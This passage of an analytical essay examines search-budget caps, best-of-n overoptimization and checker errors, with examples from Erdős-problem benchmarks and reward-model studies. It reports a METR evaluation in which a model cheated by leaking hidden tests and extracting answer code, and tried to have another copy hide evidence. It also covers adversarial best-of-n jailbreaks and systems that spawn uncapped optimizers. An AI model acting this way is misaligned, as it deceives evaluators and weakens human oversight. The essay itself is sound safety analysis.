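The main objection to using this study against caps concerns its scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success once any of its submissions was correct, and on HealthBench they used the highest score in the run. Their curves therefore cannot fall as the budget grows. If a model finds the right answer on its third submission and replaces it with a wrong one on its fourth, the run still counts as a success, though a user who took the final answer would have the wrong one.

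This way of scoring in effect gives the system a perfect checker that picks out the correct answer whenever the search finds one. It measures which answers a search can reach, so it bears on the claim that a cap removes capability. It can't test the opposing claim that more search eventually makes the chosen answer worse.

The objection applies mainly to the runs without feedback. With feedback, the system stops once it submits a correct answer, so a user would receive that answer. The exception is HealthBench, where no model ever earned full marks. But the feedback comes from an answer key, which real users seldom have. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

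For the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried two stricter rules, which counted only the first or only the last submission. Under these rules, which are closer to real use, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached correct answers and then abandoned them. SWE-Bench Pro showed no drop because models that found a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the gain from searching depends on having a good way to choose. The main curves therefore overstate what users would receive on most of these benchmarks. The lower solve rates do not show whether the stricter curves would turn downward at large budgets.

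HealthBench also had an unreliable grader. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, gave scores that typically differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. The scores were too high about as often as too low, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out in the average. But they don't cancel out when only the highest of several scores counts. This is another case of the winner's curse, and it probably inflates the gains from repeated attempts on HealthBench. The same grader was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, where it could compare each answer with a reference and accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

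### Open problems with a $300 limit

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 of these conjectures, all open in August 2026. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, and Bloom is a mathematician who keeps the standard online catalogue of Erdős's problems. Bloom chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

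For each conjecture, a model must write a proof or a disproof in Lean, a proof assistant. It gets one attempt, capped at $300 and 72 hours of working time. In the first official results, published in September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved one for $218 and proved the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

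Epoch accidentally tested a looser cap. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch counted spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts had actually spent $545 to $572 each. With this larger budget, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. Epoch left this result out of the official score because it cost $405, above the $300 cap. Nearly doubling the cap thus raised the number of solutions from two to three, though numbers this small prove little, and Astra had paced its work according to the wrong prices.

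Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, for a total of over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. Eleven times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that these attempts were not systematic. Even so, they show how unevenly difficulty was spread:

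| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Under a cap of $300 per attempt, Astra would have kept ten of these fourteen successes but lost three of the five conjectures. Under a cap of $100, it would have kept only two successes, both on the same conjecture. Lowering the cap from $300 to $100 therefore reduces successes more than proportionally, because a proof that takes at least $150 of work cannot appear for $100, whereas independent draws have no such threshold. The losses above $300 are probably larger than the table shows, since some attempts may have stopped before reaching a proof that a larger budget would have found.

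For most of the other conjectures, the evidence fits both views of caps. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, two to five on each, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate was probably below about 1.7%. A cap of three attempts would give up a great deal if the rate were 1%, but nothing if it were zero.

Later solutions show that AI could solve many of these conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's regularly updated page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people and AI systems as of October 29, 2026. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Epoch lists outside solutions without their costs, so its list does not show how much of the progress came from a better policy and how much from a wider search.

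### The price of failed searches

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which also searches for Lean proofs. According to Aarhus University, where one of the paper's co-authors works, the system resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns. The university says a problem typically cost a few hundred dollars, with running times of hours or days.

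Reporting only the cost of successful searches can make a tight cap look cheaper than it is. *h1*, a 2026 paper on automated theorem proving, follows Tsoukalas and colleagues in reporting costs this way when it compares its results with those of AlphaProof Nexus. When solutions are rare, this can greatly understate the total cost. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the cap is 100 attempts, successful searches take about 50 attempts on average, but the developer pays for 10,000 attempts per solution once the failures are included. Someone who saw only the average of 50 might conclude that a cap of 100 was generous.

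A better policy can matter more than an elaborate search. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on the same 492 sequence conjectures, with a cap of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, against 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. On a smaller set of 100 conjectures, with the cap raised to $200, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29%. The sets differ, so the larger budget may explain only part of the rise. If it explains all of it, quadrupling the cap increased the success rate by about a third.

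### A checker that accepts only proofs

None of these results on open problems shows a peak, because Lean checks the proofs. Overoptimization requires wrong answers that score higher than right ones, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In Iyengar's formula for a pass/fail checker, almost all accepted answers are then correct, and more search can only help. Without such a checker, very few accepted answers may be correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a sweep of Erdős problems in which DeepMind's researchers graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct".

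To guard against models that try to cheat the checker, Epoch uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It checks the submitted statement against a trusted copy, rejects any unapproved assumption and verifies the whole proof again in isolation from the model. Epoch says that Lean itself surely has bugs, but expects false positives to be extremely rare.

The statement that Lean checks is the weaker point, because a correct proof can still settle a different question from the one mathematicians meant. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements AlphaProof Nexus resolved belong to seven problems, only four of which it unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, it settled a variant and left the main question open. For another, the answer depended on the interpretation of "density". A search across hundreds of statements will tend to find those that are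 easier than intended, so some overoptimization can remain even with a perfect proof checker. Bloom reduced this risk for the 68 conjectures by choosing among existing versions and reviewing the new ones himself.

An attempt also fails if the model finds a valid argument but cannot write it in Lean, which lowers p and makes any cap more restrictive. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof in ordinary language was 18 pages long. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A $300 cap has to cover both searching for an idea and formalising it, and for a proof of that size, formalising alone could use up the budget.

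## The view that a cap which costs nothing buys little safety

Some argue for caps that don't reduce performance, and others argue against caps because of lost performance. A third argument concerns harm. On this view, a cap set where performance peaks may not reduce performance, but it removes only the harm that already shows up as lost performance. People wanted caps because they worried that a wide search may turn up something harmful. A mathematician who searches widely risks little but money, because Lean rejects a bad proof however long the search runs, but few tasks have a checker that strict.

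The position of the peak depends on what the developer measures. Any harm that lowers the measurements moves the peak toward less search, and a cap placed there removes that harm. Other harm does not change the measurements, so it does not move the peak. If one bug fix in a thousand also opens a security hole that neither the tests nor the reviewers look for, the measured curve is the same as if the hole did not exist.

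Mild optimization is meant to guard against harm of this kind. In LessWrong's car-painting example, the system may also have to change as little else as possible, and the measure of that change may contain a subtle flaw. A system that drives the measure to its absolute minimum pushes hard toward outcomes that exploit the flaw, while a mild one may never exploit it. No performance test covers the flaw, because nobody knows about it. LessWrong treats mildness as a fallback that engineers should not plan to rely on, and says they should still fix every flaw they know of.

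The *performance peak* is the search budget at which measured performance is highest. The *safety peak* is the budget at which true reward, which also counts unmeasured harm, is highest. On this argument, a useful cap may have to be set below the performance peak, which would reduce measured performance.

### One ceiling for proofs and disasters

Best-of-n can return only outputs that the policy has drawn. If a single draw falls in some set of outputs with probability a, then at least one of n draws falls there with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, which is never more than n·a. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most n, no matter which checker is used.

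An exact formula from Beirami and colleagues gives the same limit for a single output when no two outputs tie. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than the output, and G the probability that it scores lower. Best-of-n returns the output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. This equals F − G, the output's probability in a single draw, times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so best-of-n makes the output at most n times as likely.

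The derivation holds whatever the set contains. Suppose the policy solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and produces a disaster once in a billion. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of a solution is at most 10% and the chance of a disaster at most one in a million. Cutting the candidates to 100 lowers both upper bounds tenfold, to 1% and one in ten million, so the ratio between them stays at 100,000 to 1.

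These are upper bounds for one task. If a company runs the system on a million tasks with 1,000 candidates each, the upper bound is one disaster on average. A cap of 100 candidates lowers it to 0.1.

A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare events. The divergence is an average, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare output barely changes it. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a hundred, while keeping the relative odds of all other outputs the same, takes only 0.15 nats. A limit of 10 nats, OpenAI's rough figure for how far reinforcement learning can go before true reward declines, would permit a disaster about half the time. Training won't necessarily cause such an increase, but a limit on divergence doesn't rule it out.

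A threshold rule also limits how much more likely any output can become, though the developer may not know the limit beforehand. If the system redraws until a score clears a threshold, and a share w of draws clears it, each acceptable output becomes 1/w times as likely. If one draw in a million clears the threshold, the factor is a million. Beirami and colleagues conclude that this method raises the score more than best-of-n does for a given amount of computing, but moves further from the policy for a given improvement in score.

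### When the checker favours one side

The two probabilities stay in step only while the ceilings are close to the true values, and that depends on the checker. If a share t of all draws scores higher than the disaster, best-of-n returns the disaster with probability of about

n · a · (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹

The first two factors multiply to give the ceiling. The last is the chance that none of the other draws beats the disaster. If solutions outscore disasters, t is at least one in 10,000, and a wide enough search nearly always finds a solution that outscores the disaster. If disasters outscore everything, t is zero and their probability keeps rising as the search widens.

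| Candidates | Chance of a solution | Chance of a disaster that outscores solutions | Chance of a disaster that only solutions outscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220 million |

In the last column, tightening the cap from 100,000 to 10,000 makes the system about 800 times as risky, and it solves fewer tasks.

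Attackers can exploit the other extreme. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The attacker's checker gives its top score to harmful answers, so the search shifts the model's output about as far as it can for a given n.

A developer can try to make safe outputs score higher by having the checker reject harmful ones. But this only works for harm that somebody has already recognised, and the argument for a lower cap concerns harm that nobody has. For unrecognised harm, the cautious assumption is that a disastrous output may score higher than the solution.

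### How far apart the two peaks can be

On that assumption the example gives a definite distance between the peaks. Write p for the chance of a solution per attempt, as before. After n attempts, one more brings a first solution with probability of about p·e^(−pn), because the earlier attempts have probably found one already if n is large. It brings a disaster with probability of about a. Suppose a disaster does H times as much harm as a solution does good. The disaster also displaces a solution, so its full cost is 1 + H. Further search stops being worthwhile when

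p · e^(−pn) = (1 + H) · a

and solving for n gives

n = (1/p) · log(p / ((1 + H) · a))

A developer who counts a disaster as just another unsolved task has set H to zero and will find the performance peak.

| Harm of a disaster, measured in solutions | Best number of attempts | Chance of a solution | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just a failed task) | 115,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 8,700 |
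| 1,000 | 46,000 | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 23,000 | 90% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 100,000 | none | 0% | none |

If the disaster is 10,000 times as bad as the solution is good, the safety peak comes at a fifth as many attempts as the performance peak, and stopping there lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. For a single hard task, a cap below 10,000 attempts is the best choice only if the disaster is between about 37,000 and 100,000 times as bad, which is a fairly narrow range. If the disaster is worse than that, the developer should not run the task at all, and if it is milder, a wider search is better.

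The developer can't tell from measured performance where it stands in this table. The system solves 99% of such tasks at 46,000 attempts and 99.9% at a million. On a benchmark of a hundred tasks, the two scores would differ by about one task, but the chance of a disaster is more than twenty times higher at a million attempts.

The developer also cannot easily measure a, the rate of disasters among draws. To be 95% confident by sampling that this rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion draws without a disaster, and a way to tell a disaster from an ordinary answer in each. The developer therefore has to estimate the safety peak from guesses, but with enough reliable grading can at least look for the performance peak.

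### Capping each step leaves the whole uncapped

All of this assumes that the system chooses once, among complete outputs. If it instead chooses at every step, the factors multiply. Ten steps of best-of-16 draw only 160 options but allow a factor of 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Drawing 160 complete plans and keeping one would allow a factor of at most 160.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the policy takes each step one time in eight, so it produces the whole plan about once in a billion attempts. If the checker always scores the harmful option highest, best-of-16 at each step picks that option 88% of the time, so the system completes the plan 28% of the time. Choosing among 160 complete plans instead would produce it at most once in 6.7 million tasks.

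The same multiplication makes search by steps attractive, because it makes a rare proof more likely just as it makes a rare disaster more likely. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing among blocks of text, instead of complete answers, generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. So a developer who compares systems by the number of candidates drawn will conclude that search by steps takes little compute, and can easily miss how much more selection it applies.

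A cap on the whole task leaves little room at each step. To keep the total factor near 1,000 over ten steps, the system may choose between only two options each time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Over a hundred steps, it could choose between two options at ten steps and would have to take the policy's first suggestion at the other ninety. For agents that take hundreds of actions on one task, a per-step cap that looks strict may give almost no guarantee about the result, while a cap on the whole task comes close to forbidding selection.

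### Searches outside the count

A system may also start a search that no cap covers. According to LessWrong, this could happen without any wish to evade the limit, because a system that accepts any plan above a threshold may accept a plan to build a maximizer. People do something similar when they automate a job because that takes less effort than doing it. LessWrong proposes counting the second system's optimization against the first system's limit, so that building a hard optimizer would not count as mild, however easy it is.

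It is hard to say where such a rule should begin, because even a thermostat, in LessWrong's example, forces part of the world towards a target. A ban on everything that adds optimization would rule out most useful work.

The factor-of-n ceiling still holds in these cases, but it multiplies a higher starting probability, because the relevant set contains every output that leads to disaster, including programs that do harm only when they run. Suppose the policy starts an uncapped helper in one attempt out of 50, and one helper in a million causes a disaster. That route alone has a probability of one in 50 million per attempt, 20 times the one in a billion assumed earlier. With 1,000 candidates the ceiling is now one in 50,000, whereas a developer who had looked only at the first system's own answers would have expected a ceiling of one in a million.

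A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary plans, has some protection against building a maximizer. According to LessWrong, it is not indifferent between building one and acting itself, because it tries not to narrow the future too much. That protection depends on building maximizers being unusual under the ordinary policy. If the policy has learned from software agents that routinely start other agents, building one is no longer unusual.

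### Eleven hours or 270

The disasters described so far are invented, but a case from 2026 shows with real numbers how far a measured score can move away from what people wanted. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the result that June in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

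The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

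| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

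METR did not vary the search budget, so its result can't show that a cap would have reduced the cheating. But it does show that on long tasks an automatic score may overstate intended success more than twentyfold. A developer who used such a score to find the performance peak would count the exploits as successes and set the cap too high. The factor-of-n ceiling would not help much either, because it limits only rare outputs. Once n exceeds 1/a, the ceiling is above 100%.

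Other models cheat much less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at the lowest of these rates, a search could find cheats. If a model cheated in 0.8% of draws on a given task, and the checker gave the cheats its top score, best-of-16 would return a cheat 12% of the time and best-of-100 would return one 55% of the time.

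METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since the same monitoring would probably have caught worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If cheating became harder to detect, the performance peak would move outward with no change in the harm.

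In METR's next update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Each score on work like this takes an expert's time, so a developer would struggle to draw the curve that has the peak.

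### What a free cap is still worth

The reply to this argument is that searching past the performance peak adds risk without improving performance, and a cap at the peak prevents this. In the example where disasters outscore solutions, a search of a million candidates has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. A cap at the performance peak of 115,000 candidates reduces this to one in 8,700 without losing any solutions. That is still more risk than a cautious developer would accept, but no other safety measure sacrifices less performance. A developer who already stops early to save computing gains nothing from the cap.

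Setting the cap below the performance peak may also sacrifice little where the search only improves on answers that are already usable. On the illustrative reward curve used earlier for Gao's experiment, the peak is at about 1,400 candidates, and a cap of 50 keeps 90% of the gain from searching. Compared with a cap at the peak, it lowers the ceiling on the probability of any rare disaster 28-fold.

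The exchange is much worse for hard problems with rare solutions, where a 28-fold reduction in the ceiling costs about 96% of the successes.

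## Whether more search makes results worse depends on the checker

A checker that is right on average can still fail in a wide search. Best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so the result depends on how often the checker is right about its few highest scores. Any cap reduces capability if those scores go to right answers, but a cap can leave capability intact if they go to wrong answers, because true reward then falls as the search widens.

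### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Yano and colleagues study tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. If the policy is right 30% of the time, a search over n candidates yields about 0.3n right answers and 0.7n wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

At first, the averages decide this contest. Moving from one candidate to two makes a difference only if one is right and the other wrong. Let w be the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. The second candidate then changes the success rate by

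p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

which is positive if w is above one half. In a very wide search the averages hardly matter, and the side whose scores reach further up wins. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that is the side with the wider spread. The two conditions combine into four patterns:

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Success rate as n grows | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises throughout | 18% |
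| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls throughout | 10% |

The last column applies the bell-curve conditions to the scores that Yano and colleagues collected on problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. By those conditions, more search would eventually make results worse on seven problems in ten. This would strongly support the claim that caps don't reduce capability if the decline began after, say, twenty candidates, but it may begin only after more candidates than anyone could draw.

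To estimate when the fall begins, Yano and colleagues use the same √(2 log n) rule for the highest of n draws that underlies Gao's fitted law. Let μc and σc be the average and spread of the right answers' scores, and μw and σw those of the wrong answers' scores. The two maxima are level when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With a gap of 1 between the averages, the result depends heavily on the gap between the spreads:

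| Gap between spreads | Candidates at the crossover (n*) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 268,000 |
| 0.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

A developer would notice the first two crossovers but never reach the last. A checker with a gap of 0.4 fails almost at once, but halving the gap to 0.2 makes it work for any search most companies would pay for.

The same checker can fall at either end of this range. Yano and colleagues report score averages and variances for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. By these figures, the crossover for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct is at about 125 candidates on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school word problems, and about 25,000 on the harder MATH benchmark. For answers to MATH by Pythia-12B, an older and weaker model, the two spreads are almost equal, and the crossover is at more candidates than any search could generate.

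The crossover is also not the best place to stop, because the success rate peaks earlier. Suppose the policy is right 30% of the time, wrong answers score 0 on average with a spread of 1.3, and right answers score 1 on average with a spread of 1. A numerical calculation gives these success rates:

| Candidates | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 51% |
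| 260 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 25% |

Performance peaks at about 20 candidates, while the formula puts the crossover, n*, at 260. By 10,000 candidates, the system does worse than with a single attempt. Yano and colleagues call n* a crossover scale and warn that it is not the exact optimum.

The bell-curve condition probably also overstates how often more search will make results worse. It depends on the spread of all the scores, including the low ones, but best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer. On GSM8K, for all six reward models that Yano and colleagues tested, the wrong answers' scores trailed off further downward than upward. Much of their extra spread therefore came from obviously bad answers, which scored too low to be chosen over the right ones.

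### True reward by score rank

A more general treatment does without bell curves and without a sharp line between right and wrong. Gui and colleagues start from the ranking by proxy score, from 0 to 1, that also gives the KL formula for best-of-n, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. Weighting Q by the winner's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, gives the average true reward of best-of-n:

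V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues credit this identity to earlier work, including that of Khalaf and colleagues, and build on it. The scores enter only through their order, so a developer who squares or rescales all the (positive) scores changes nothing. At 64 candidates, half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile.

A small flaw in a checker can make a wide search less accurate than a single draw, as an invented example shows. Suppose answers in the lower half of the checker's ranking are right 40% of the time, those between the middle and the 99th percentile 70% of the time, and those in the top 1% only 20% of the time, because the checker ranks a few fluent wrong answers too highly. A single draw is right 54.5% of the time. Best-of-5 reaches 67%, but best-of-32 falls to 56%, best-of-100 to 38%, and a very wide search to about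 20%. A developer who tests the checker on random pairs of answers will hardly notice the flaw, since only about one pair in fifty includes an answer from the top 1%.

The identity also gives the value of one more candidate. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current best, and the result then changes by the difference in Q between their ranks. The probability that the best of n candidates ranks below u and the new one ranks above u is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of the 33rd candidate therefore depends mainly on how Q changes around the 97th percentile, and the effect of the 1,001st on how Q changes around the 99.9th.

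Gui and colleagues prove that the curve V(n) can't have more turns than Q. If true reward rises with score rank all the way to the top, more search never hurts. If Q rises and then falls, V(n) rises at most once and falls at most once, so a developer who could measure true reward could safely stop adding candidates as soon as another one brings no gain.

### Three kinds of error

What makes Q fall near the top? Gui and colleagues start with the simplest case, where the proxy score is the true reward plus an error that doesn't depend on it, and true reward can't exceed some maximum. Let a right answer have a true reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. An answer with a very high score s then has two possible explanations. It may be right, with an error of s − 1, or wrong, with an error of s. If f is the probability density of the errors,

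odds that it is right = odds before scoring × f(s − 1)/f(s)

so the score is informative only as long as the smaller error is clearly more probable than the larger one. The table works this out for a policy that is right one time in ten and three kinds of error. The density of the bell-curve errors falls as e^(−t²/2), that of the Laplace errors as e^(−t), and that of the heavy-tailed errors only as t⁻⁴.

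| Proxy score | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% right | 23% right | 64% right |
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 23% | 10% |

With bell-curve errors, a huge error is much rarer than a slightly smaller one, so an answer with an extreme score is almost certainly right. More search keeps helping, but slowly. To leading order, the remaining failure rate shrinks as exp(−√(2 log n)/σ), where σ is the spread of the errors, which is slower than any power of n. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so beyond a certain score the evidence stops improving and the success rate levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is nearly as probable as an error of 99. An extreme score then shows only that the checker made a huge mistake,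 and the winner of a very wide search is no better than a random draw.

Only heavy-tailed errors give a peak at a finite budget, and where the peak lies depends largely on how heavy the tail is. For errors from Student's t-distribution, a standard family of heavy-tailed curves, Gui and colleagues calculated the best budget when half of all answers are right. It is 5 candidates with one degree of freedom (a very heavy tail), 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, reward eventually fell at every noise level they tried when errors had up to six degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it did not fall within that range, although in theory it eventually must.

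Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had already argued in an earlier paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), as Yano and colleagues summarise it, that a reward model's errors dominate among high scores, especially when they are heavy-tailed, and that a penalty on KL divergence can't fix this. As with rare disasters, a large rise in the probability of a rare output barely changes the divergence. Suppose the share of outputs that score above t is t⁻³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A trained policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average proxy score by about 1, at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Aiming for outputs that score above 100,000 gives the same rise at an even smaller divergence. A cap on n limits this, because best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely.

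Yano and colleagues disagree with Kwa and colleagues about whether a heavy tail is harmful in itself. They argue that more search can still improve results when a checker occasionally gives extremely high scores, provided that right answers receive most of those scores.

Gui and colleagues find that bell-curve errors never cause a fall in quality in their three cases, which assume errors of the same size for good and bad answers. Yano and colleagues get a fall from bell curves on most problems because they let wrong answers have wider errors. Gui and colleagues also find that if errors are largest for the worst answers, even bell-curve errors drive a wide search toward those answers, because an extreme score most likely comes from the group with the largest errors. In six simulations of this kind, four showed a clear fall by 512 candidates, and in the worst of them best-of-n ended below a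 random pick. In one of the four, the checker still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Errors of this second kind fit Gao and colleagues' explanation for their falling curves, which is that wide searches turn up answers unlike anything in the checker's training data. The checker may badly misjudge such answers, and they are more often bad. Independent errors alone could at worst reduce the search's results to the level of a single draw, but Gao's fitted law falls below that level.

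### How often the curve turns down

To find out how common these falls are, Gui and colleagues used public data on five tasks: MATH, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each task had about 500 questions, divided among four language models, with 32 candidate answers per question. Thirteen reward models had scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model. For each pairing, Gui and colleagues compared the top four candidates by score with the average of all 32.

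In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top four were right at least as often as the average. The six exceptions were all in programming:

| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Loss by 32 candidates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus-7B meets the strict test for a rise followed by a fall. For the four models that gave the best results with one candidate, adding a second already made results worse, so a cap in these cases would mean not searching at all.

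These six checkers were poor throughout. Shown a right program and a wrong one, they preferred the right one between 39% and 54% of the time, which is about the same as chance or worse. A developer could reject them on that basis, without a theory of tails. The wrong programs that fooled them looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more often valid code with a description of what the function does.

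Whether a checker failed also depended on which model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B, the top-scoring programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct were right 13 points more often than that model's average, while those by Claude 3 Haiku were right 13 points less often than its average. Each of the other five checkers also helped with one model's programs and hurt with another's. This casts doubt on the hope, raised by Gao's results, that a developer could keep the same cap when the policy changes.

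A second experiment produced one more clear fall. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given the question along with the answer, no fall was large enough to rule out chance. When they were given only the answer, the success rate with one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at four candidates and then dropped by 6 points. The clear fall disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unfamiliar layout of the input was apparently part of the cause.

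A search of 32 candidates is too small to reliably reveal a flaw in the far tail. If the checker goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of scores, best-of-32 encounters the flaw about 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that even a curve that rises smoothly up to a given budget can't rule out a later fall.

Yano and colleagues searched much further, with 10,000 answers to each problem. For all four reward models they tabulate, the average success rate was still rising at 8,192 candidates. With the best model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. But more search made results worse on some problems. On the subset they class as affected, the same model's success rate fell from about 16% at 256 candidates to about 5% at 8,192. Some of that drop must be due to chance, because searches of 8,192 candidates from a fixed pool of 10,000 keep returning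 the same few top-scoring answers. Performance declined particularly often with a fifth reward model, whose results they present separately.

In the available counts, rising curves are more common than falling ones, at least for average success on tasks with a definite answer. Falls occur mostly with weak checkers or on a minority of problems. Neither paper tests open-ended requests like those in Gao's experiment, where true reward is a matter of degree and human judges disagree. Yano and colleagues leave them to future work.

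### What a false positive costs

Many checkers give no graded score and simply accept or reject. Here the two main views meet in a single piece of arithmetic. Let ε be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts, and suppose that it accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)ε)

For an easy bug that the policy fixes 30% of the time, a checker that passes one wrong program in a hundred is quite good enough, and 98% of accepted programs are right. For a task that the policy solves once in 10,000 attempts, the same checker is nearly worthless:

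| False-positive rate (ε) | Accepted answers that are right | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 100 |

The false-positive rate matters relative to the success rate, so harder tasks need stricter checkers. A proof assistant such as Lean falls at or below the bottom row for nearly any task.

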